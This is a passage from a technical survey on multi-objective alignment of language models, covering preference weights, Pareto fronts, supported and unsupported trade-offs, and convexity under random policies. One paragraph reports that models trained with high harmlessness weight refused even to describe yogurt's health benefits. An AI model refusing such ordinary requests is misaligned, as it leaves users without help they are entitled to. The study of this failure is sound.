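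Running every specialist for every token is also slow. Lin and colleagues instead train one small reward model that takes the user's weights as input and guides a larger model, whose parameters stay fixed. A 7-billion-parameter reward model can guide a 65-billion-parameter language model this way. They argue that separately trained reward models combine poorly because none is trained to account for the others. The derivation suggests that separate training is not itself the problem, since exact specialists combine exactly over whole responses. The poor results would then come from imperfect training or from the token-by-token rule.

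*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model instead of several specialists. It prompts the model with each preference in turn and multiplies the resulting next-token probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. To keep the text coherent, it also multiplies by the model's probabilities when one prompt describes all the preferences. As the response grows, the method estimates how well the text so far satisfies each preference and shifts weight towards those it has neglected. On 945 questions with four preferences each, Llama-3.1-8B satisfied all four in 73% of its responses with this method, compared with 66% when the preferences were simply included in the prompt. Qwen3-8B improved from 70% to 75%. Shifting the weights probably helps in this test, which weights all four preferences equally, but it could work against a user who deliberately gave a preference a low weight.

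### Why evenly spaced weights give uneven results

When a user moves a slider that sets the weight, equal steps usually change the model by unequal amounts, as Das and Dennis pointed out in 1997. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) explains this by treating the best model for each weight as a point that moves along the Pareto front as the weight changes. The point's speed is the distance it moves, measured in the two losses, per unit change in the weight. Where the speed is high, a small change in the weight skips a long stretch of the front.

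The earlier example with L₁ = x² and L₂ = 4(1 − x)² shows how uneven this can be. With weight w on L₁, the best x is 4(1 − w)/(4 − 3w).

| Weight on L₁ | L₁ | L₂ | Distance from the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.01 |

Weights from 0.8 to 1 cover 69% of the front's length. According to Jiang and colleagues' formula, the point moves along the front 64 times as fast at w = 1 as at w = 0. Six points spaced evenly along this front would need weights of 0, 0.70, 0.85, 0.92, 0.97 and 1.

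For a policy with a KL penalty and a single prompt, the speed also has a simple formula. Let J₁ and J₂ be the average rewards, each minus the KL penalty, and let w be the weight on the first. As w rises, J₁ − J₂ grows at the rate Var(r₁ − r₂)/β, where the variance is over the policy's own responses. Because the policy is already the best for its weights, a tiny move along the front leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so the rates of change of J₁ and J₂ satisfy w·J₁′ + (1 − w)·J₂′ = 0. Solving these two equations gives

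speed = √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂) / β

The square root varies only between 0.71 and 1, so most of the unevenness comes from the variance, which is small when nearly all the policy's responses make the same trade-off and large when the policy is divided between responses that make different ones. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, one that scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and one that scores the reverse. Raising w from 0 to 0.2 leaves the probability of the first response below 1%, but raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 increases it from 12% to 88%. Most of the slider's effect is therefore concentrated around w = 0.5, and a smaller β concentrates it in an even narrower range.

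SURF, a method by Jiang and colleagues, chooses weights that spread the trained models more evenly along the front. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a model briefly for each one and measures the distances between neighbouring points on the front. From these distances it estimates how far along the front each weight's point lies, chooses new weights that should divide the front into equal parts and continues training from the existing models. SURF was tested on Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it finds. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring points was 17 times the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 1.45.

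Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness to the post. With six weight vectors and equal training for each, SURF reduced the ratio of the largest to the smallest gap from 5.9 to 2.9. The 2.9 figure varied widely between batches of test prompts, but the standard deviation of the gaps relative to their average also fell by about half. So far, SURF works only for two objectives. Rescaling one reward, for example by multiplying it by ten, also changes which points count as evenly spaced.

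### Hypervolume

Researchers usually score a set of trade-offs by its hypervolume. They choose a reference point that is worse than every point in the set on every objective, and measure the region between the reference point and at least one point in the set. With two rewards, this region is an area. For the points (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) and a reference point of (0, 0), the area is 6, and without (2, 2) it would be 5. A larger hypervolume means the set reaches higher rewards, covers a wider range or fills more of the space between the extremes.

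The choice of reference point can change which set of points has the larger hypervolume. Measured from (0, 0), the two points (1, 3) and (3, 1) have a hypervolume of 5, and the single point (2.2, 2.2) has 4.84. Measured from (0.9, 0.9), the pair has 0.41 and the single point has 1.69. Lee and colleagues place the reference point just below the lowest score that any of the compared methods obtained on each reward, so adding one bad method can change how the others rank.

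Hypervolume is also a poor measure of how evenly points are spaced. Jiang and colleagues tested five methods on the fishing and wood task, adding a KL penalty that curves its otherwise straight front. The hypervolumes were all between 0.239 and 0.240, while the ratio of the largest gap between points to the smallest ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. Spacing can't replace hypervolume as a measure, though, because averaging parameters on Deep Sea Treasure gave almost perfectly even points that were not on the front. In the summarisation experiment, SURF raised the hypervolume by only 7%, less than one standard deviation.

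A more serious problem for users is that hypervolume ignores which weights produced which point. A model that became more helpful whenever a user asked for more harmlessness could get a perfect score. Lee and colleagues therefore also compute the weighted reward of the model's responses at each weight vector, using that vector's weights, and average the results. In their summarisation test, a method called Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of five methods but the highest average weighted reward.

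### Which weights to train on

A model that takes weights as input can be trained on only some of the possible weights. Developers usually draw these from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for numbers that add up to one. With two objectives, parameters of (1, 1) make every split equally likely, while smaller values favour uneven splits and larger values favour nearly even ones. Gupta and colleagues got their best results with values of 1.0 for chat and 0.7 for summaries.

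Lee and colleagues found that no single setting for sampling weights during training worked everywhere. They tried (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5) on two pairs of objectives. The (5, 5) setting, which mostly samples near-equal weights, was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness. It was the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the model produced only a narrow range of trade-offs.

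Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. At each step it samples eight responses under weights drawn from the current distribution, then shifts the distribution towards weights with low weighted scores. It then trains the model on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution. Lee and colleagues compared it on LLaMA-2-7B with the two averaging methods, with Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt, and with Panacea, which feeds the weights into small added layers. In the table, the lowest weighted reward is for harmlessness and helpfulness, at whichever weight vector gave the worst result:

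| Method | GPU-hours | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Hypervolume, humorous and helpful | Lowest weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO also matched or beat the 11 separately trained models, using about a tenth of the compute. The separate models had probably not reached their best, since a single model shouldn't be able to beat models that are each optimal for their weights. On summaries, where the two rewards hardly conflicted, MAESTRO's hypervolume was about the same as Bone Soups'.

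One weakness of MAESTRO is that a model's weighted score can be low even when more training wouldn't improve it. Suppose the best possible rewards are (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the extremes and (0.6, 0.6) with equal weights. Even a perfect model scores 1 at the extremes and only 0.6 with equal weights, so MAESTRO would keep favouring equal weights when the model could no longer improve there. The gap between the model's score and the best achievable score would be a better guide, but measuring it would require the separate models that the method is meant to avoid.

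The trained model responds to its weights. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, it listed some if helpfulness had all the weight, added advice about laws and licences if the weights were equal, and refused if harmlessness had all the weight. Some of this ability carried over to a pair of objectives it had not trained on. But the weights control the scores of particular reward models, which can differ from the qualities they are named after. On one dataset, models given a high weight on harmlessness refused even to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored such refusals highly, but another harmlessness model, which Lee and colleagues had kept out of training, penalised them.

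## Trade-offs that no fixed weights can select

Letting users choose the weights doesn't give them every trade-off a model could make. If the Pareto front is convex, each point on it has the best weighted sum for some weights. On other fronts, a user may want a Pareto-optimal model that doesn't have the best weighted sum for any weights.

### Three models and a straight line

Researchers call a Pareto-optimal point supported if at least one weight vector makes it the best, even in a tie, and unsupported otherwise. The name comes from the supporting line that passes through each supported point, which unsupported points lack.

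Suppose a developer can choose among three models with these rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, respectively: A (1, 0), B (0.4, 0.4) and C (0, 1). No model dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, A's total is w, C's is 1 − w, and B's is always 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or C always beats B.

| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C | Best |
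|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | C |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A and C |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |

If the developer improves B to (0.6, 0.6), its total becomes 0.6. B is now best for w from 0.4 to 0.6, where neither w nor 1 − w exceeds 0.6. This is because B has moved from below the straight line between A and C to above it. The midpoint of that line, (0.5, 0.5), is better than the old B on both rewards but worse than the new B on both.

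An unsupported point can be the only one a user likes. Someone who judges a model by the lower of its two rewards would value the original B at 0.4 and A and C at zero, but a slider that sets the weights would offer only A or C. Interpreting the user's wishes better wouldn't help. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a language-model agent that turns plain requests into settings for an optimiser. One application is assigning orders to food couriers. Ceyhan notes that what the user can get depends on which combining rules the optimiser offers, and that weighted sums generally find only supported points.

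### The proof

The general result is older than its use in machine learning. Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben (2020), in *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives*, credit it to Koski (1985) and Das and Dennis (1997). Das and Dennis, in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, already called it well known and gave a geometrical argument for why it holds.

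Here is a proof for losses. Let A, C and P be achievable points, and suppose that some point M on the straight line between A and C has a lower loss than P on every objective. Then P is not best for any weight vector:

1. Since M lies between A and C, it equals tA + (1 − t)C for some t between 0 and 1.
2. The weights are non-negative and at least one is positive, so M has a lower weighted sum than P.
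3. M's weighted sum is t times A's plus (1 − t) times C's. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers that go into it, so A or C has a sum no higher than M's.
4. Therefore A or C has a lower sum than P, whatever the weights.

With two losses, a suitable M exists whenever P lies between A and C and strictly above the line that joins them. The proof uses M only to compare P with A and C, so M doesn't have to correspond to any model.

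Anyone who wants to escape the conclusion has to deny one of three premises:

- **The weights are fixed.** Step 3 applies the same weights to A, C and P. It fails if the weights change during training, or if the developer combines the losses by some rule other than a weighted sum.
- **Training finds the true optimum.** The proof establishes that P doesn't have the lowest sum. Training that stops early, or gets stuck, can still return P.
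- **The developer can't mix models.** If the developer could use A for some responses and C for others, chosen at random, the average losses could equal M's. The four steps would still be valid, but P would no longer be Pareto optimal, and missing it would cost nothing.

With more than two objectives, it may take more than two other models to show that no fixed weights select a given model. Suppose three specialists score (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, and a fourth model scores 0.3 on each. Any point on a line between two specialists has a zero on one objective, so it can't beat the fourth model on all three. But the average of all three specialists is 1/3 on each objective, so for any weights that sum to 1, the best specialist's weighted sum is at least 1/3, while the fourth model's is 0.3.

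This test is exact under the mild condition that every achievable point that isn't Pareto optimal is dominated by one that is. In *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, Neussel and Stein (2026) quote the theorem that a point is best for some weights if and only if no average of other Pareto-optimal points, in any proportions, is better on every objective.

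The condition "better on every objective" matters because weights can be zero. Suppose three models have losses (0, 2, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The average of the first two is (1, 1, 0), which is lower than (1, 1, 1) on the third loss and equal on the others. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, all three models tie at 1, but any positive weight on the third loss gives at least one of the first two models a lower sum than (1, 1, 1). A developer could therefore select (1, 1, 1) only by giving the third objective zero weight and happening to pick that model from the tie.

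Könen and Stiglmayr (2025), in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, found conflicting definitions for such cases, sometimes within a single publication. They call a point supported only if strictly positive weights can select it, and weakly supported if some of the weights may be zero. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, allows zero weights for supported points. The definition used here does too, so (1, 1, 1) counts as supported.

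Alignment papers often state the result in terms of the front's shape. Lu and colleagues, for example, write that weighted sums recover solutions on the convex portions of the front and fail on the concave ones. This slightly overstates what weighted sums can reach, because a convex stretch of a front for losses can still lie above a line between two other points on the front. Suppose the front runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with a small convex bulge around (0.6, 0.6). With equal weights, the sum at (0.6, 0.6) is 0.6, which may be the lowest in the neighbourhood, but at either end it is 0.5. The point is unsupported, although gradient descent could easily stop there.

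### A quarter circle

The same thing happens when the trade-off varies continuously. Let a single parameter θ, between 0 and 90 degrees, control a model with losses

L₁ = cos θ, L₂ = sin θ

As θ rises, the point (L₁, L₂) moves along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). L₁ falls and L₂ rises throughout, so every point is Pareto optimal. The curve bulges towards the upper right, away from low losses, so the front is not convex.

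With weight w on L₁, the weighted sum is

S(θ) = w cos θ + (1 − w) sin θ

Its derivative is −w sin θ + (1 − w) cos θ, which is zero when tan θ = (1 − w)/w. At that point the front has slope −w/(1 − w), as at the solution in the convex example. But the second derivative is −S(θ), which is negative, so this point has the highest sum on the front. The sum is w at one end (θ = 0) and 1 − w at the other (θ = 90°), and the smaller of these is the lowest sum on the front.

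| Weight on L₁ | θ where the derivative is zero | Sum there | Best L₁ | Best L₂ | Lowest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76° | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 56° | 0.72 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.49 | 46° | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.51 | 44° | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 14° | 0.82 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

At w = 0.5 the solution jumps from one end of the front to the other. The balanced model at 45°, with a loss of 0.71 on each objective, has the highest weighted sum on the front when the weights are equal. As w increases, the lowest weighted sum rises steadily to 0.5 and then falls without a jump, so a developer who records only that total for each weight won't notice that the two losses have swapped values.

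### What a developer would see

Degrave and Korshunova produced this pattern in a toy problem by changing only the model and keeping the two losses and the optimiser the same. With one model, adjusting the weight α moved the result along the front. With the other, the results fell into two clusters, each neglecting one of the losses, and no value of α gave a balanced result.

They explain the clusters by the shape of the front. The balanced model they wanted was a saddle point of the weighted sum, where the sum rises in some directions and falls in others. The quarter-circle example shows this if we add a second parameter s that multiplies both losses by 1 + s². The sum is then (1 + s²) · S(θ), which rises as s moves away from zero but falls as θ moves in either direction from the point where its derivative is zero. Gradient descent brings s to zero, which puts the model on the front, and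 then moves the model along the front to one end.

Which end it reaches depends on where it starts. If θ starts below the angle in the table, gradient descent reduces it to 0. If it starts above, gradient descent raises it to 90°. Changing the weight moves the dividing angle, and so changes which starting points lead to which end. Here are the final losses from three starting points:

| Weight on L₁ | True best | Start at 20° | Start at 50° | Start at 80° |
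|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 0.6 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0.9 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

A developer who always starts at 80° will see the jump at a weight of about 0.15, and one who starts at 20° will see it at about 0.73. Tuning the weight can produce only the two ends, but each developer might conclude that the problem just needs more careful tuning.

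Stopping early can produce a compromise, as Degrave and Korshunova mention with some irony. Suppose training on the quarter circle starts at 46° with equal weights and uses their toy settings of 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.02. Progress near the saddle is slow, so after 200 steps the losses are roughly 0.5 and 0.9. If training continues, they reach 0 and 1 by step 300. The model at step 200 is Pareto optimal in this example, but the starting point and the number of steps determined that trade-off, not the weights.

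Degrave and Korshunova say these dynamics often go unnoticed because developers rarely plot one loss against the other. Instead, developers watch the total loss, find the results sensitive to α and keep tuning. Degrave and Korshunova are also right that nobody can draw the whole front for a practical model, but a developer can still plot the final losses from every run.

They write that with a convex front every starting point leads to the same solution. That holds for their toy model but not in general, because gradient descent can still get stuck among the dominated models behind a convex front. They also warn that a loss can be convex in the model's outputs and still leave a front that isn't convex. This happens with the quarter circle. If the outputs are a and b, the losses L₁ = a and L₂ = b are linear and therefore convex, but the front is not convex because the model can only produce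 pairs with a² + b² = 1.

If a model can produce every combination of outputs, or of other intermediate quantities, in some convex set, and the losses are convex on that set, then the Pareto front is convex no matter how complicated the dependence on the parameters is. Jiang and colleagues use this approach to restate a problem in "hidden" variables that give the same Pareto front as the original ones.

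Real networks can jump as well. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) studies the effect of increasing the weight on one common term, the weight-decay penalty for large parameters. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it follows three networks from different starting minima and marks five sudden transitions. In the one it describes, error rises gradually with the weight, then jumps as the parameters jump to a different region. The paper explains that weight decay creates a saddle point where the error landscape is concave, which resembles the quarter circle. But this explanation covers only what happens near one solution. A jump may only mean that the solution training had been following stopped being a minimum, so it doesn't prove that the models in between were unsupported.

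### Flat stretches and corners

A front with a straight stretch can look just like a dented one. Moving B in the three-model example shows the difference. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of Pareto-optimal point, and B can be any of them:

| B's rewards | Kind of point | Weights on helpfulness for which B is best |
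|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | Supported, extreme | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Supported, not extreme | 0.5 only, tied with A and C |
| (0.4, 0.4) | Unsupported | None |

B, at (0.6, 0.6), is a corner of the front. A developer who changes the weight from 0.45 to 0.55 gets the same model and may think the weight has no effect. *Efficient gradient calculation of the Pareto optimal curve in multicriteria optimization* attributes this insensitivity to points where the front has no single slope, so many lines can touch it there.

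When B is at (0.5, 0.5), it lies on the line between A and C. Bachtler proves that a supported point of this kind is best only for weights that also make the extreme points around it best. So no weights single B out, and a developer who tries a weight of 0.4 and then 0.6 will get C and then A, just as if B were unsupported.

Repeated training with the weights that give both ends the same weighted sum can distinguish a flat stretch of the front from a dent. Runs from different starting points should stop at different places along a flat stretch, because every point on it ties, but in two clusters if there is a dent. Noise in training will blur this difference. A flat stretch is also much easier to fix, because a slight curve, which a KL penalty can add, makes its middle points the best for some weights. A deep dent would remain despite such a slight change.

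A gap can also appear because the developer tried weights that were spaced too far apart. Suppose harmlessness is on a scale twice as large, so that A is (1, 0) and C is (0, 2), and let B be (0.51, 1.02). B is extreme and supported, but it is best only for weights on helpfulness between about 0.66 and 0.68. A developer who tried only multiples of 0.05 would miss it.

Raimundo and colleagues describe non-inferior set estimation, a method from 1979 that avoids this problem. With two objectives, it takes two neighbouring models, finds the weights that give them equal weighted sums, and optimises again with those weights. In the last example, A and C tie at a weight of 2/3, so the next run finds B. The method then repeats this step for A and B and for B and C. If a run finds nothing better than the two models it started from, every remaining compromise between them is either on the line joining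 them or unsupported, and no other weights will do better. That one run can replace a long search if it finds the true optimum.

Fixed weights can always reach the ends of a front. Bachtler proves that the model with the best value on one objective is always an extreme supported point, if the developer breaks ties by the next objective, then the next, and so on. The only models that a dent can put out of reach are compromises between the objectives, and developers usually use a weighted sum to find a compromise.

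### Where dents come from and how common they are

A choice between different strategies can create dents in the front. De Weer and colleagues studied the automatic design of physical structures, where different layouts offer different trade-offs between goals such as low weight and stiffness. Each family of similar designs has its own local front, and the overall front is made up of segments of these. The overall front can dent inward or break where the best designs switch from one family to another. In their experiments, weighted sums could produce clusters of designs with gaps between them.

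Something similar could happen with language models. Suppose models that reason at length achieve (error, length) losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5), while models that answer directly achieve (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1). Joining each family's points with straight lines gives a convex front. But the combined front has a dent at (0.5, 0.5), where the families meet, because the midpoint between (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2) is (0.4, 0.4), which is lower on both losses. Near equal weights, a tiny change in the weights would switch the best model from long reasoning to direct answers, and no weights would select the model at (0.5, 0.5).

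In combinatorial problems, such as choosing which items to pack into a knapsack, dents are normal. Könen and Stiglmayr report that unsupported points typically outnumber supported ones. However, *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set* found that in knapsack and assignment problems, the supported points alone almost always represent all the Pareto-optimal points well. Presumably there are enough supported points that most unsupported ones are close to one. On the quarter circle, by contrast, the only supported points are the two ends, and the balanced model is far from both. The width of the gaps between supported points therefore matters more to a developer than the number of unsupported points.

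The evidence for neural networks is weaker. Degrave and Korshunova state that most applications have fronts with both convex and concave parts. *PINNverse* (2025), which concerns networks trained to fit both measured data and a physical equation, makes the same claim about neural networks in practice and says this makes them hard to tune. But Degrave and Korshunova also say that drawing the front is impossible for any practical application, which leaves their claim without much support. Their toy example proves only that changing the model can create a concave part.

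Whether a point is supported also depends on how the developer measures each loss. In the earlier convex example, the losses were x² and (1 − x)², and each point could be selected by some choice of weights. Replacing each loss with its square root gives x and 1 − x, which trace a straight line. Replacing each with its fourth root gives √x and √(1 − x), which trace the quarter circle because their squares add up to one. Both changes preserve how the models rank on each loss, so the same models remain Pareto optimal, but after the second change weights can select only the two ends.

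Neussel and Stein prove that smooth, increasing transformations of each loss keep every supported point supported if they are all convex, as squaring is for positive losses. If one of them is not convex, such as a square root or a logarithm, it makes a supported point unsupported for some sets of models. Min–max scaling and standardising with fixed constants only shift and stretch each loss, so they change which weights select a point but not whether any weights do.

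## Whether random outputs remove the problem

The proof that weights miss some trade-offs assumes that the developer can't mix models. But a language model's outputs are random, so it can answer a prompt one way 30% of the time and another way the rest of the time. If it can do this in any proportions, and the developer judges it by its average rewards, the Pareto front has no dents and every point on it is best for some weights, so there are no unsupported points for the theorem to apply to.

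### The proof for one prompt

Take a single prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y. The average of reward i is

Jᵢ(π) = Σ π(y) rᵢ(y)

which is linear in the probabilities. A mixture that follows policy π with probability t and policy π′ otherwise gives response y with probability tπ(y) + (1 − t)π′(y). Putting this into the formula gives

Jᵢ(mixture) = t Jᵢ(π) + (1 − t) Jᵢ(π′)

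for every reward at once. Every point on the line between two achievable points is therefore achievable too, which makes the achievable set convex. The supporting-line argument then provides non-negative weights for each Pareto-optimal point. The same proof works for many prompts, because the overall average is just an average over prompts.

Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example are three responses instead of models. The achievable set is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), and its Pareto front is the line from A to C. Weights still can't select B, but B is no longer Pareto optimal, because an equal mixture of A and C averages (0.5, 0.5).

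A language model writes one token at a time, so it isn't obvious that it can follow a mixture of two others. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a construction that works for any policy with a memory of what it has done so far. Let P and P′ be the probabilities that each of the two models would have written the text so far, and let p(a) and p′(a) be their probabilities for the next token a. The mixture gives token a the probability

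[ t P p(a) + (1 − t) P′ p′(a) ] / [ t P + (1 − t) P′ ]

so it leans towards whichever model was more likely to have written the text so far. Suppose a frank model begins 90% of its responses with "Sure" and a cautious model 10%. In an equal mixture, a response that has begun with "Sure" should continue with 90% of the weight on the frank model. Keeping the weights at 50% throughout would produce responses that start like one model and finish like the other.

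### Decisions in sequence

An AI agent that searches the web or runs code takes actions that change what it faces next. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which earns rewards and sets the probability of each possible next state. A discount factor γ below one makes later rewards count for less.

A stationary policy chooses each action based on the current state alone. Mixing looks harder for such a policy because it keeps no record of which of two policies it started out following. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the achievable sets of stationary policies are convex when there are finitely many states and actions, and that each Pareto-optimal policy is the best under some non-negative weights. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets had irregular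 shapes.

Their own proof shows how to move a policy's rewards in any desired direction by adjusting its actions in several states together. They also note a second proof, based on older work, which counts visits. Let μ(s, a) be the average number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Each average total reward is then Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a), which is linear in μ. The possible values of μ are the non-negative solutions of

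Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in state s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The equation says that the agent has to have entered a state as often as it acts there. Because the equations are linear, an average of two solutions is another solution. Any solution also comes from a stationary policy, the one that takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total for that state. Every mixture of two policies therefore has a stationary equivalent with the same average rewards.

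Qiu, Zhang and colleagues later proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) that the achievable set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024), Li, Ju and Shroff showed that its corners belong to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action taken in just one state, so their algorithm can trace the whole front by moving from corner to corner. Grand-Clément also proves that strictly positive weights can select any Pareto-optimal policy on a polytope, so none requires a zero weight, as the ends of the earlier curved front did.

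These results assume that the objectives differ only in their rewards. An agent might instead serve two groups of users who react differently to the same action, so that each group is a separate environment with its own objective. In an example from Grand-Clément, the only stationary policy that scores 1 in the first environment scores 0 in the second, while a policy that changes its action after the first step scores 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Even in this case, the set of scores that policies with memory can achieve is always convex, and a language model has memory if its input includes the earlier conversation. But the right weights may be of little use, because finding the best policy for equal weights in two such environments is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

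### Ties, and how the KL penalty breaks them

Even when the front is convex, weights may give the developer little control. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that on a polytope, almost all weight vectors lead to a corner. Each flat side behaves like the earlier straight front, where only one ratio of weights allowed a compromise, and training would reach the right compromise only by luck.

The KL penalty solves this problem. As before, let each objective be its average reward minus the penalty, so that with normalised weights their weighted sum is the usual training target. The KL divergence is strictly convex in the policy, so a mixture of two different policies has a smaller divergence than the average of their divergences. The mixture's average rewards lie on the line between those of the two policies, so after the penalty it scores higher on every objective than the average of their scores.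 The front therefore stays convex. Two different policies also can't tie for the best weighted sum, because their mixture would have a higher one.

Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 0.1. The best policy for each weight is then:

| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11% | 11% | 79% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
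| 0.5 | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 79% | 11% | 11% | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

(The averages leave out the KL penalty.) Without the penalty, the best policy would jump from C to A as the weight passed 0.5. The penalty makes the policy change smoothly, so the developer can reach the compromises in between, but these are mixtures of A and C. B had a third of the probability in the reference model, and no choice of weights leaves it with more than 16%.

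Lu, Herman and Yu prove a more general version, in which the developer adds the same strongly concave bonus to every reward. One such bonus is entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. With such a bonus, each weight vector has a single best combination of rewards, which moves continuously as the weights change. They tested an entropy bonus on four simulated robots, training one policy to follow many weight vectors. It earned more reward and learned faster than two earlier methods based on weighted sums. They varied the size of the bonus on only one robot, where a large bonus made training steadier but lowered final performance.

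### Why a non-convex map doesn't imply a non-convex front

Lu and colleagues, who proposed dynamic reward weighting, claim nearly the opposite. They argue that a language model's random responses make the map from parameters to objectives highly non-convex, so no fixed weights can reach the best trade-offs. The premise is probably true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Whether a trade-off is supported depends on which combinations of rewards the model can achieve, not on how the parameters produce them.

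For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ gives response A with probability σ(θ) and response C otherwise, where σ is the logistic function. Its average rewards are σ(θ) and 1 − σ(θ). Neither is convex or concave in θ, but as θ varies, the two rewards trace the straight line between C and A. If the probability of A were (1 + sin θ)/2 instead, the rewards would move back and forth along the same line as θ increased, and the front would still be straight.

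The reverse can also happen. On the quarter circle, the losses were linear in the model's outputs but the front was dented. Randomness tends to fill in such dents. In practice, this applies to Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine game on which Jiang and colleagues tested SURF. Their two losses are not convex in the policy's action probabilities, but they are convex in the visit counts μ, so the front is convex and their method could cover it by changing the weights.

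A non-convex map can still prevent gradient descent from finding the model with the best weighted sum. This training failure could happen on a front of any shape.

### Policies that can't mix

Deep Sea Treasure became well known for the opposite result. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues introduced the game in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008), where they argued that weighted sums have fundamental limitations and offered test problems with known fronts. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and loses one point for every step. According to *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the original version has ten treasures, worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The shortest routes to them take 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 13, 14, 17 and 19 steps, so each treasure is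 a Pareto-optimal choice for a submarine that always takes the same route.

Only the first and last treasures are supported. The last is worth 123 points more than the first and takes 18 more steps to reach, a gain of 6.8 points per step. The best policy is to fetch the 124 if the weights penalize each step by less than 6.8 points of treasure, and to take the 1 if they penalize it by more. The other eight treasures all lie below the line joining these two. At 9 steps, for example, the line is at about 56 points, but the treasure there is worth 16.

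Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed this by training agents with weights across the whole range. The policies they found with weighted sums had an average hypervolume of 762, exactly what the first and last treasures give alone. All ten treasures would give 1,155, and a rule that isn't a sum reached 938. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, also found only the extreme solutions with weighted sums. The treasure worth 50 lies above the line between its two neighbours, so Van Moffaert and colleagues aren't quite right to describe the front as entirely concave. That treasure is still unsupported because it lies below the line between the ends.

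The submarine doesn't have this problem if it can choose its route at random. If it heads for the first treasure half the time and the last one otherwise, it averages 62.5 points in 10 steps, which is more treasure in less time than the 50-point treasure that takes 14 steps. Once random policies are allowed, all eight middle treasures are dominated, so missing them loses nothing on average. Qiu and colleagues prove in general that weighted sums can select every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic.

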